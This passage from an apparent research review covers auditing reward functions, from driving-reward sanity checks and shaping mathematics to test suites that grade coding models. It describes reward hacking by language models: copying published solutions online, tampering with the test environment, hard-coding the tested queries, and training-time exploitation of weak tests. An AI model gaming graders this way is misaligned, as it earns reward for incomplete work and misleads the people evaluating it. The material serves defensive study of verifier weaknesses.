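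These three functions have the three lowest coefficients in the study, so the score picked out the ones with an obviously odd incentive. It was less useful for the other eight, whose coefficients lie between 0.61 and 0.81. A function with 0.62 produced perfect landings, while one with 0.68 produced none. The function with 0.73 gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That captures most of the goal except where to land, but gives an agent very little to learn from.

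Both groups found the work laborious, averaging 50 adjustments without the coefficient and 44 with it. Muslimani and colleagues then fitted the eight weights automatically to the expert's 148 comparisons. Agents trained on the fitted weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of practitioners who saw the coefficient. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's standard reward function, which uses the same eight terms, landed on the pad 100% of the time.

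### From four numbers to a program

None of these participants read code written by a language model, which in some ways should be harder to judge. In Hungry-Thirsty, four numbers specify the reward for every possible situation, while the winning programs in Text2Touch run to dozens of lines. People who don't total the rewards along a walk to the food when there are only four possible values are unlikely to do so when each reward is a sum of exponentials.

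Names and comments could make prediction easier, because they show what each term is for. If a term labelled as a penalty shrinks as the robot's force grows, the mismatch is a clue that the reader wouldn't get from numbers alone. But labels can also falsely reassure people, as the label on the reversed force penalty in ICPL did. In Lunar Lander, participants reversed some of the signs even though every term had a name and a description.

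The tasks also differ from an audit. In the choice experiment, participants knew that one of the two functions was better and could be right half the time by guessing. An auditor usually has a single program and doesn't know whether it contains an error. In the other two experiments, participants had to write a working reward function, which may be harder than finding a fault in someone else's. The researchers didn't ask participants in any of the three experiments which term an optimizer would exploit, or how.

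The participants were mostly students and researchers who were new to the task, and the two grid-world sessions lasted an hour or an hour and a half. An engineer who has worked with a robot for months might do much better. The results are therefore stronger evidence of what people do without prompting than of what they could do. Most errors in Hungry-Thirsty came from not adding up rewards, and a checklist could remind readers to add them up.

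An experiment with language models gives some support to the idea of a checklist. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 different kinds of feedback after short training runs and had it revise its reward code. The success rates below are for the agents trained on the final code.

| Feedback to the model | Key-and-door task | Harder corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 69% | 12% |
| Results and a general list of common failures | 88% | 71% |
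| Results, the list and specific warnings | 98% | 87% |

On the corridor task, most of the improvement came from the general list, which is the same for every program and so only describes common errors. The other differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The experiment measured whether the model wrote better code, not whether it could predict how a given program would fail.

No published study appears to have asked people or language models to predict which term in model-written reward code an optimizer would exploit. Some work comes close. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed ways to test how well people understand a robot's reward function, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of ways to explain one. Both aim to help people work with a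 robot, not to find errors in the reward function before training.

Most research on language models concerns diagnosis after the behaviour has occurred. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), the model in systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward sees evidence about training outcomes and has to infer which incentives caused a failure. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether models can spot reward hacking in 517 coding runs. GPT-5.2 did best, with a detection rate of 63% when it could compare runs and 45% when it judged them one at a time. An auditor reading reward code before training would not have the behaviour these models were shown.

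*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) comes closest to prediction, because it uses a language model to look for test suites that accept wrong solutions before anyone trains on them. But test suites are a different kind of reward from robot reward code. The study also found that unchecked flags did about as well as random ones when compared with other models' scores.

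Wang and colleagues have released their generated reward functions and training logs, which would supply most of the material for the missing experiment. A researcher could hide the logs, ask readers to name the term each agent would exploit, and check their answers against what the agents did. For a program with five terms, a random guess would be right one time in five.

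## What do careful audits of written reward functions find?

The best case for readable reward functions comes from research on self-driving cars, from when people still wrote the functions by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist venues.

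The reward functions in those ten papers are short, and most add up three to five terms, such as a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Without training any agents, the auditors calculated returns from the formulas and some facts about each task, which anyone with the same information could have done. They found that seven of the nine functions they could test give a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

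### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues audit reward functions with eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The code and a view of what the task is for | 13 of 19 papers use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
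| 2. Wrong order of preference | The code and the environment | 7 of 9 functions rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong tolerance of risk | The code, the environment and an acceptable crash rate | All 9 tolerate too many crashes |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The behaviour of a trained agent | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The code and a list of what matters | No count |
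| 6. Redundant attributes | The code | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The authors' account of their work | 8 of the 8 teams that gave one |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication | 9 of 10 papers |

The first check is for shaping, meaning terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result. Examples from the papers include staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Designers who use shaping can still pass if they choose a form known to be safe or give a good argument for their own. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them separated it from the real objective or offered a guarantee.

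This check requires some judgment. One paper's reward function includes a term for keeping to the right when the road is clear. Knox and colleagues point out that keeping right is legally required in some US states, where the term would measure obedience to the law, but is only a habit in others.

The second check compares two runs that people would easily rank, and the third extends the comparison to gambles. The next part works through the calculations for both.

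In the fourth check, the auditor watches a trained agent for undesirable behaviour and asks whether the reward function encourages it. To test a suspicion, the auditor can compare the return of the observed run with that of a version with the bad behaviour edited out. If the observed run has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. The survey's one example comes from a racing game, where cars took poor lines through bends because the reward function rewarded them for staying in the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already noticed and removed anything worse. This check can't be done just by reading the reward function, because some errors show up only under optimization.

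The fifth check looks for outcomes that matter but have no term in the reward function, such as passengers' comfort. Knox and colleagues give no count for this check, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, list nine publications whose reward functions leave out comfort altogether. They also criticize the common fixed penalty for collisions, which is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

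The sixth check is for results that the function counts twice. For example, if one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, both penalize the same accident.

The seventh check is whether the designers adjusted the reward function until their agent behaved well. Knox and colleagues warn that such a function may suit only the algorithm and training time used during the adjustments. They accept the practice when the designers are adjusting a separate shaping term, or when an agent's behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want.

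The last check is whether a publication gives the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers did, so the auditors had to write to the other nine papers' authors. One author didn't know how much simulated time a step represented or how long the route was, so the auditors assumed 30 steps per second and a route of 1 km.

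Model-written reward code should do better on this last check, because a program has to be complete to run, and researchers can release the files containing the time limit and discount factor along with it.

### How likely a crash can be before staying parked is better

Take the car from the previous section, for which a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the probability of a crash is $q$, the average return from driving is

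$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q.$$

This is above zero whenever $q$ is below one in six. The reward function therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on 16% of its trips. In general, the break-even probability is

$$q^* = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}},$$

where each $G$ is the return of a whole run.

One of the published reward functions gives almost the same result. It trains a car to cross an intersection, with a reward of 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds.

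| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 | 0.8 |
| Waiting until the 20-second limit | 100 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −10.1 |

The break-even probability is $1.8 / 10.9$, or about 16.5%. On a path of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres.

This was one of only two functions to pass the second check. The other tolerates a crash on about 3.8% of trips, or roughly one per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, which implies that such a driver would crash in about one in 100,000 of the 20-metre crossings. For the first function to tolerate crashes no more often than that, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is rough because intersections are more dangerous than most stretches of road, but the gap is very large.

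The result also depends on details outside the reward function. The same paper includes intersections with blocked views, where the time limit is 60 seconds. The penalty for waiting there is 3 instead of 1, which raises the break-even probability to about 35% if a crossing still takes four seconds. The calculations also leave out discounting. Applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every step lowers the original break-even probability from 16.5% to about 13%.

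The seven functions that failed the second check have no break-even point, because driving has a higher return than staying parked even when a crash is certain. One of them was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the function adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for destroying the car completely. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes gets 501, while a parked car gets 0. Another of the seven is for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

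All nine functions give a successful drive a higher return than a crash, so an agent that can drive safely has an incentive to do so, and the flaw doesn't imply that the trained cars would crash on purpose. The flaw matters when the agent can't drive safely, for example in a snowstorm, and the sensible choice is not to set off.

Designers also have a reason for keeping collision penalties low. An agent early in training will crash often, and if the penalty is very high, it may learn to stay still and never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think there are better solutions, such as starting from a policy that can already drive or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. They did not test either solution.

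The calculations contain a mistake. The second function's collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, but the printed return for a crash, −515.71, omits the speed. The full formula gives about −2,342. The published threshold of 3.8% matches the correct figure, so the conclusion stands, but audits done by hand also need to be checked.

The second and third checks don't require readable code. An auditor could run a neural network reward model on recordings of a crash and a parked car and compare the total rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest using their checks on learned reward functions too. With a readable function, the auditor doesn't need the recordings and can see which number to change. The checks for shaping, missing attributes and redundancy depend much more on reading the code.

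### A safe form of shaping that readers can recognize

The survey found no paper that used a form of shaping guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, although one such form, potential-based shaping (introduced in an earlier section), has existed since 1999. It uses only terms of the form $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which cancel over a run, so the guarantee holds even if the potential $\Phi$ is badly wrong. A reader therefore only has to confirm that the terms have the right form and meet a few conditions, without predicting what an optimizer will do with them.

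First, the $\gamma$ in the formula has to be the agent's own discount factor. Leaving it out and rewarding progress as $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ adds $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ to the correct term, a small bonus on every step for being in a promising state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 80 near the goal, the bonus is 0.8 per step, the same amount that made hovering worthwhile for the robot in the earlier example.

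The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. A tiny world from *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) shows why. An agent needs two forward moves to finish and gets a reward of 1 for the second. Its only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing at once is worth 0.9, while never finishing is worth at best about −0.47. If the final state has a potential of −5 and the others have 0, the value of finishing at once falls by $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$ to −3.15, so the best policy is never to finish.

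Correct code can look wrong when the potential rises towards the goal and then drops to zero at the end, because the last step subtracts the extra reward the agent has collected on the way. A reader who didn't know the rule might remove the drop and break the guarantee. In tasks that never end, the potential instead has to stay within fixed bounds, so that discounting makes the leftover term vanish.

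The guarantee is also relative to the original reward function. If that function ranks a crash above staying parked, the shaped one will too.

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the idea to a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on each. They present a proof that wrong scores can't change the best policy. However, their formula uses the old subgoal for both states, even on the step where the agent moves on to a new one:

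$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

When the subgoal changes from $g$ to $g'$, the terms no longer cancel, leaving $\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s',g')$ if we ignore discounting. If the old subgoal is complete and scores 1 while the new one scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus of nearly 1.

That bonus can make a pointless detour increase the total reward. If the task reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and an unnecessary subgoal takes ten steps, the detour reduces the task's discounted reward by about 0.1 but adds a bonus of almost 1. Unnecessary subgoals are common in this system. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested the language model on 20 tasks, its plans had eight subgoals on average, and 5.3 of them matched nothing in the reference plans. Their numerical test of the proof passed, but it used a world with no subgoals to change. Replacing the first $g$ in the formula with $g'$ would restore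 the cancellation.

The example supports the case for readable rewards, because a reader can find the error in one line without training anything. It also shows that a reader shouldn't accept the label "potential-based" without checking the formula.

### Does model-written code use it?

Systems that let a language model write any reward terms generally do not use the safe form. Hounwanou and colleagues say that Text2Reward and Eureka lack the guarantee. Wang and colleagues say the same of their own generated rewards, which omit the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for standing still.

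Other systems have a model supply only the potential. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) describes three ways to build one from a language model's feedback, and *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives potentials from a model's plans. If a person writes the surrounding formula once and checks it carefully, nobody has to audit each new potential for errors that would change the best policy. Checking that formula would be much less work than reading hundreds of free-form programs.

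Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy. A bad potential can slow learning, and even a good one may not help much. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Shaping also requires a correct reward to start from, which is easy to write for opening a drawer but not for running like a human.

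### Is it practical to check by hand?

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and they doubt that people can carry out all eight. For example, they say that in a domain as complex as driving, it is "impractical to manually verify" whether a reward function unintentionally encourages bad behaviour. They call for automatic validation and suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations.

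The objection is convincing for the fourth check, because nobody can list every situation a car might meet, and a loophole may depend on an unusual one. It is much weaker for the second and third checks, which exposed serious problems with about a page of arithmetic per function. Abouelazm and colleagues also found many faults by reading, such as that a reward for distance travelled can be positive even when a car drives away from its destination.

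Automatic tools can do some of the auditing. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small state machine and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program called UPPAAL can then check whether a stated property holds across the model's possible behaviours. For example, it can check that the comfort reward falls when acceleration or turning speed exceeds 80% of its maximum, and that other rewards can't make up for a lost safety reward. Someone still has to think of the properties and build a vehicle model that resembles the real vehicle.

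Auditing reward code could be fast, judging by a system that audits model-written control code, which chooses a machine's actions directly. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) checks each program against 11 formal requirements in a median of 0.05 seconds. At that speed, checking all 400 candidate reward functions for one Eureka task would take about 20 seconds. Some requirements are checked with interval analysis, which works out the range of a program's outputs from the range of its inputs. Others concern monotonicity, meaning that an output should only rise, or only fall, as some input grows.

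Both methods would suit reward code. Interval analysis would have shown that a quantity in one of Eureka's programs for the robotic hand ranges from −1 to 0.5, although a comment gives its range as 0 to 1. Checking that penalties never shrink as the penalized quantity grows would have caught the reversed penalties in Eureka's and ICPL's programs. But such tools also make mistakes. The audit ran 65 checks on the best control program and reported no errors, even though the program violated one of the 11 requirements in a way that the tests missed.

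### Has anyone audited model-written rewards this way?

No published study appears to have applied the eight checks to reward code written by a language model. Driving would be the obvious place to start. *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a success rate 22% higher on average than with expert-designed rewards. That rate measures how well the agents drove in simulation, not the crash risk above which the reward function favours staying parked.

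The largest review is in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on a racing game. The researchers read 200 model-written reward functions and sorted their terms into the ten most common categories. They wanted to see how varied the functions were, not to find errors, but some categories would interest an auditor. One rewards staying near the centre of the track, the same kind of shaping that led to poor racing lines in the earlier survey. Two others reward overtaking an opponent cleanly and improving the car's race position, so a function with both would reward the same pass twice. The paper includes this analysis but not the functions, so outside readers cannot check them.

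In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a system for the game Minecraft, a second language model reviews the reward code before an agent uses it. The reviewer checks whether the code matches the first model's stated reasoning, meets the design requirements and takes the game's rules into account. It can send the code back up to three times. This review is closer to an audit than a test for crashes is, but it only compares the code with what it was meant to do and doesn't work out which behaviour would earn the most reward.

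Sun and colleagues built an automated test similar to the second check into CARD, but it compares averages per step instead of whole returns.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a careful audit, with what they call a qualitative audit of generated rewards for grid worlds. The recurring faults were repeated bonuses that outweigh the task reward and misunderstandings of the environment. Bonuses too small to matter were rarer. Wang and colleagues don't report how many programs had each fault.

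They also tried adding warnings about these faults to the prompt, along with a full description of the environment. On the key-and-door task, agents trained on the first drafts succeeded 79% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 91% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a separate experiment with a basic prompt, agents trained on Haiku's first drafts had succeeded 58% of the time. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and results varied widely between runs, so it is unclear how much the warnings helped.

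The seventh check would flag most systems of this kind, because they revise the reward based on how well agents perform. Eureka may qualify for the exception for shaping, since it keeps the true objective in a separate fitness function. But Ma and colleagues trained their agents with one algorithm, so the winning program might not work as well with another.

The second check is easy to try on a program that Wang and colleagues print, their language model's first draft for the key-and-door task. It gives 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Without discounting, as in the driving audit, opening the door and going to the goal earns 1.25. Standing still with the key earns more in any episode longer than about 210 steps, even after the program's penalty in the last fifth of the episode.

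The order is reversed with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. Standing still earns at most 1, while opening the door at once and reaching the goal ten steps later earns about 1.15. An auditor would reject the bonus on the first calculation and might narrowly accept it on the second. In a short training run, the agent completed the task 29% of the time, which Wang and colleagues blame partly on the key bonus. The final version dropped the bonus, made several other changes, and reached 99%.

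## Do the test suites that reward language models get audited?

Language models that learn to program through reinforcement learning are usually rewarded by a verifier, most often a test suite. The suite runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Test suites are also readable reward code, since anyone who knows the programming language can read them. Engineers have audited them far more thoroughly than anyone has audited robot rewards.

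Test suites are an inexact comparison for model-written reward code. People wrote most of the suites discussed here, usually to maintain software rather than to train a model. A suite also tends to come with a solution known to work, which an auditor can use to check the tests. Robot reward code seldom has an equivalent. But language models have begun to write verifiers too, and the evidence on those bears directly on model-written reward code.

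A test suite can err by accepting a wrong solution, which encourages reward hacking, or by rejecting a correct one, which withholds the reward from a model that solved the task.

### What three reviewers per problem missed

SWE-bench, a 2023 set of programming tasks, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a patch, or code change, that fixes the problem. The developers' own fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution. The test suite contains tests that failed before that fix and passed after it, plus tests that should pass both before and after.

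According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems in 2024 to filter out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Three experts examined each problem independently. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to measure progress.

OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require specific implementation details. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description never mentions, and the remaining seven have other faults.

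In one of the 49, the tests import a helper function by a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In one of the 26, the developers' fix resolved three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, and unfair tests are one reason a problem can be hard. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the total would be faulty. Choosing problems that a model fails also makes it difficult to find test suites that accept wrong patches, because those suites make a problem look easy.

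Tests can also be faulty when a model passes them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Someone who checked only the tasks that model failed would not have checked this one.

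### Thirty per cent broken

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but retracted the advice five months later. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks.

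The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This fault is the most relevant to reward hacking because it lets a model earn the full reward for incomplete work. OpenAI treats the agents' labels as conservative. If that is right, experienced engineers reading the tests noticed weak ones that the agents missed, even though the agents could run them.

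### Two hours per flagged task

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the same benchmark's 731 tasks and retired another 89. The table sorts these 480 tasks by their main fault.

| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Correct solutions fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct solutions fail | 10 | 5 |
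| Grading set-up or environment decides the result | Correct solutions fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete solutions pass | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 overstates how many test suites were badly wrong. Most of the 228 repairs to the grading setup changed supporting files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Only 34 tasks had tests that checked too little, and the engineers dropped 33 of those because their rules barred them from writing new tests.

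Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of audits flagged. Software tasks are larger than robot reward programs, but the earlier estimates of five minutes to half an hour per program are probably too low for an audit that ends in a repair.

That last round allows a direct comparison between auditing tasks by reading them and by running them. In the first audit, a language model compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, Dan and colleagues had four combinations of model and software attempt every task, and a language model judged whether the attempt or the task was at fault for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which the first had also flagged.

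Reading alone flagged 146 tasks, so the overlap is just as small in the other direction. But many of those flags were weak. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

One of the faults that appeared only in use involves a program that lists the applications on a computer. If the program can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Two agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention. No attempt had solved the task before the engineers added this rule, but all five systems they tested afterward did.

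Dan and colleagues also tested each repair by asking a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, to solve the task from the edited instruction alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that engineer's solution passed the tests.

Some of the most serious loopholes were outside the tests, so nobody could have found them by reading the tests. When agents had internet access, one leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up after the researchers blocked the site it copied from. Agents could also pass by altering parts of their working environment that the tests relied on. The new version cuts off internet access and runs the tests on a fresh copy of the environment with only the agent's patch applied.

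### Attacking the tests

The repaired benchmark still accepts wrong patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan had a language model attack 100 of the benchmark's 642 tasks and found that 23 accepted an incorrect patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

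Rajan's main study covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave an attacking model each task's description, the key tests and the beginning of the gold patch, and prompted it to propose patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran these patches and checked whether the ones that passed were wrong.

The check first compares the text of the suspect patch with the gold patch, ignoring differences in layout. If they don't match, another model writes a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs once with the suspect patch and twice with the gold patch, to exclude results that vary by chance. A task counts as hackable if a patch that passes its tests gives a different result from the gold patch.

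| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure, because two correct solutions can behave differently on inputs that the description doesn't cover. Another strict count gives 16.3% for Sonnet 4, counting only the patches that a person read and labelled as hacks. The bottom row is the closest to ordinary training, in which a model doesn't see the gold patch. The sample is small and comes from only two projects, so all these rates are rough.

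The large gap between the two attackers means that a test suite's hackability depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A suite that withstands today's model may fail against a stronger one, so an audit can go out of date even if the code doesn't change.

The comparison with the gold patch also corrected an error in the audit. An earlier version of the paper reported 14 tasks (28.6%) as hackable because Sonnet 4 had found passing patches for them, but on three of those tasks the supposed exploits were the developers' own fix. When Sonnet 5.5 worked without seeing the gold patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct solution.

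To estimate how often models take these opportunities, Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on recorded runs whose patches had passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case from the description. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. The same method gave 5.4% and 2.3% in two other collections of training data. No human checked these verdicts, and two further reviews by models gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5% for the SWE-agent-LM-32B data.

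Wrong passes are rarer in published results. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 9 of 112 tasks were hackable, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models were confirmed as wrong. Most models solve the problem even when the tests would let them avoid it. This is reassuring about benchmark scores but less so about training, where a rare exploit earns the same reward as an honest solution and can become more common.

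Graders for scientific tasks held up better. Rajan gave an agent an hour on each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose tasks produce results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. The agent could probe for weaknesses but could not read the tests or tamper with the grading. It scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished.

Rajan then introduced known errors into correct outputs, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with its most important entries missing. The attacking agent had not beaten any of these five graders.

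### When models write the tests

Rajan's attempt to repair the hackable tasks is the part closest to model-written reward code. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and Rajan ran each test on the gold patch, the correct solution, before accepting the test. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Six faulty tests that were examined more closely contained ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

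Another language model then judged whether each test would accept the gold patch and reject the wrong one. Across four versions of the experiment, the judge approved a test 92 times. Running the code could settle 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. The test rejected the gold patch in 14 cases and accepted both patches in 16. Even when Rajan first discarded the tests that failed on the gold patch, the judge was wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts.

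These errors add up over a whole task. In the version without the preliminary check, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. The judge was reading short pieces of code with a known target, which should be easier than searching a reward function for an unknown fault.

Models can still write good tests despite these figures. In a later and larger effort, Rajan ran the tests and kept only those that accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong one, which left working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. The proportion of bad drafts matters much less when they are removed by running them rather than by a reader's opinion.

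### Looking for bugs before training

Software engineers often look for faults by fuzzing, or feeding a program many strange inputs and watching for mistakes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers before training starts. The method generates various kinds of wrong answers and gives them to a loose verifier and a strict one. An answer that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects may indicate a loophole.

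Ray built loose verifiers with deliberate bugs for three kinds of task. They accepted 83% of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of the wrong instructions to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. These rates don't estimate how faulty real verifiers are, because Ray chose the bugs and the test cases, so the effect of individual repairs is more informative.

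For arithmetic, the loose verifier accepted any response whose first number was correct. Requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 out of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, but tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all. Someone reading the code might have proposed all three repairs, but would have had trouble predicting that the contradiction check would do nothing.

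Ray also tested real tools. Math-verify, an open-source library for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number but no marked final answer, so this is partly a disagreement about format. A stricter tool accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses. A third tool rejected all 80 faulty inputs, but it had failed to parse any of them, so an audit that counted only false acceptances would have given it a perfect score.

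*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a large coding and reasoning model from the company Reflection, later described bugs in a verifier based on the same mathematics library. Reflection's team started from math-verify and found that it rejected some correct answers because of how they were written and accepted some wrong ones because it misinterpreted their mathematical form. The team corrected both faults.

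Beam's training involved more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and AI agents wrote many of the verifiers for its programming tasks. Each of these verifiers had to reject the original code and accept the reference solution. Language models then checked the task for faults such as hard-coded answers or tests that contradict the instructions. A stricter second check withheld the reference solution, so that the models had only the information the model in training would have. Three separate model calls assessed each criterion, and one valid objection was enough to reject the task.

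Two further judges could run code. One looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject. The other listed the requirements from the description before it saw the tests, matched each requirement to a test, and then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. For command-line tasks, Reflection also used an agent whose only job was to earn the reward without doing the work, and dropped every task it succeeded on.

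The checks continued during training. When a programming solution passed the tests, another model examined it for signs of hacking and could set its reward to zero. Other judges, called reward-integrity judges in the report, reviewed groups of attempts to see whether the successful ones had exploited gaps in the tests.

These checks go well beyond the automatic filters in robot reward design, most of which check only that a program runs. Expert annotators compared some of the judgments with their own, and the team used the results to improve the checks. But the *Beam Model Technical Report*'s description of the checks doesn't include how many tasks each one removed or how often the judges were wrong. Rajan's judge did poorly on tests it couldn't run, so error rates for the judges that only read would have been useful.

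*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does report such figures. In the benchmark, agents carry out errands with simulated phone apps. Its verifier, which is also meant to serve as a training reward, compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions. Fixed details like identification numbers must match exactly, and a language model assesses free text.

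People labelled 450 recorded runs as successes or failures, and the verifier's verdicts matched their labels 98% of the time. The verdicts of a language model judging the runs on its own matched 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Like PROF's comparison, this check can't rule out an exploit that appears in none of the runs. Still, few reward functions have been tested this much.

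### Does a loophole always lead to hacking?

Even a complete list of loopholes wouldn't show when a model will start to use them. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models 325 times on programming problems with a known loophole. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the proper tests or a much weaker check. A reader would immediately see that a model could earn the extra 3 without passing the proper tests.

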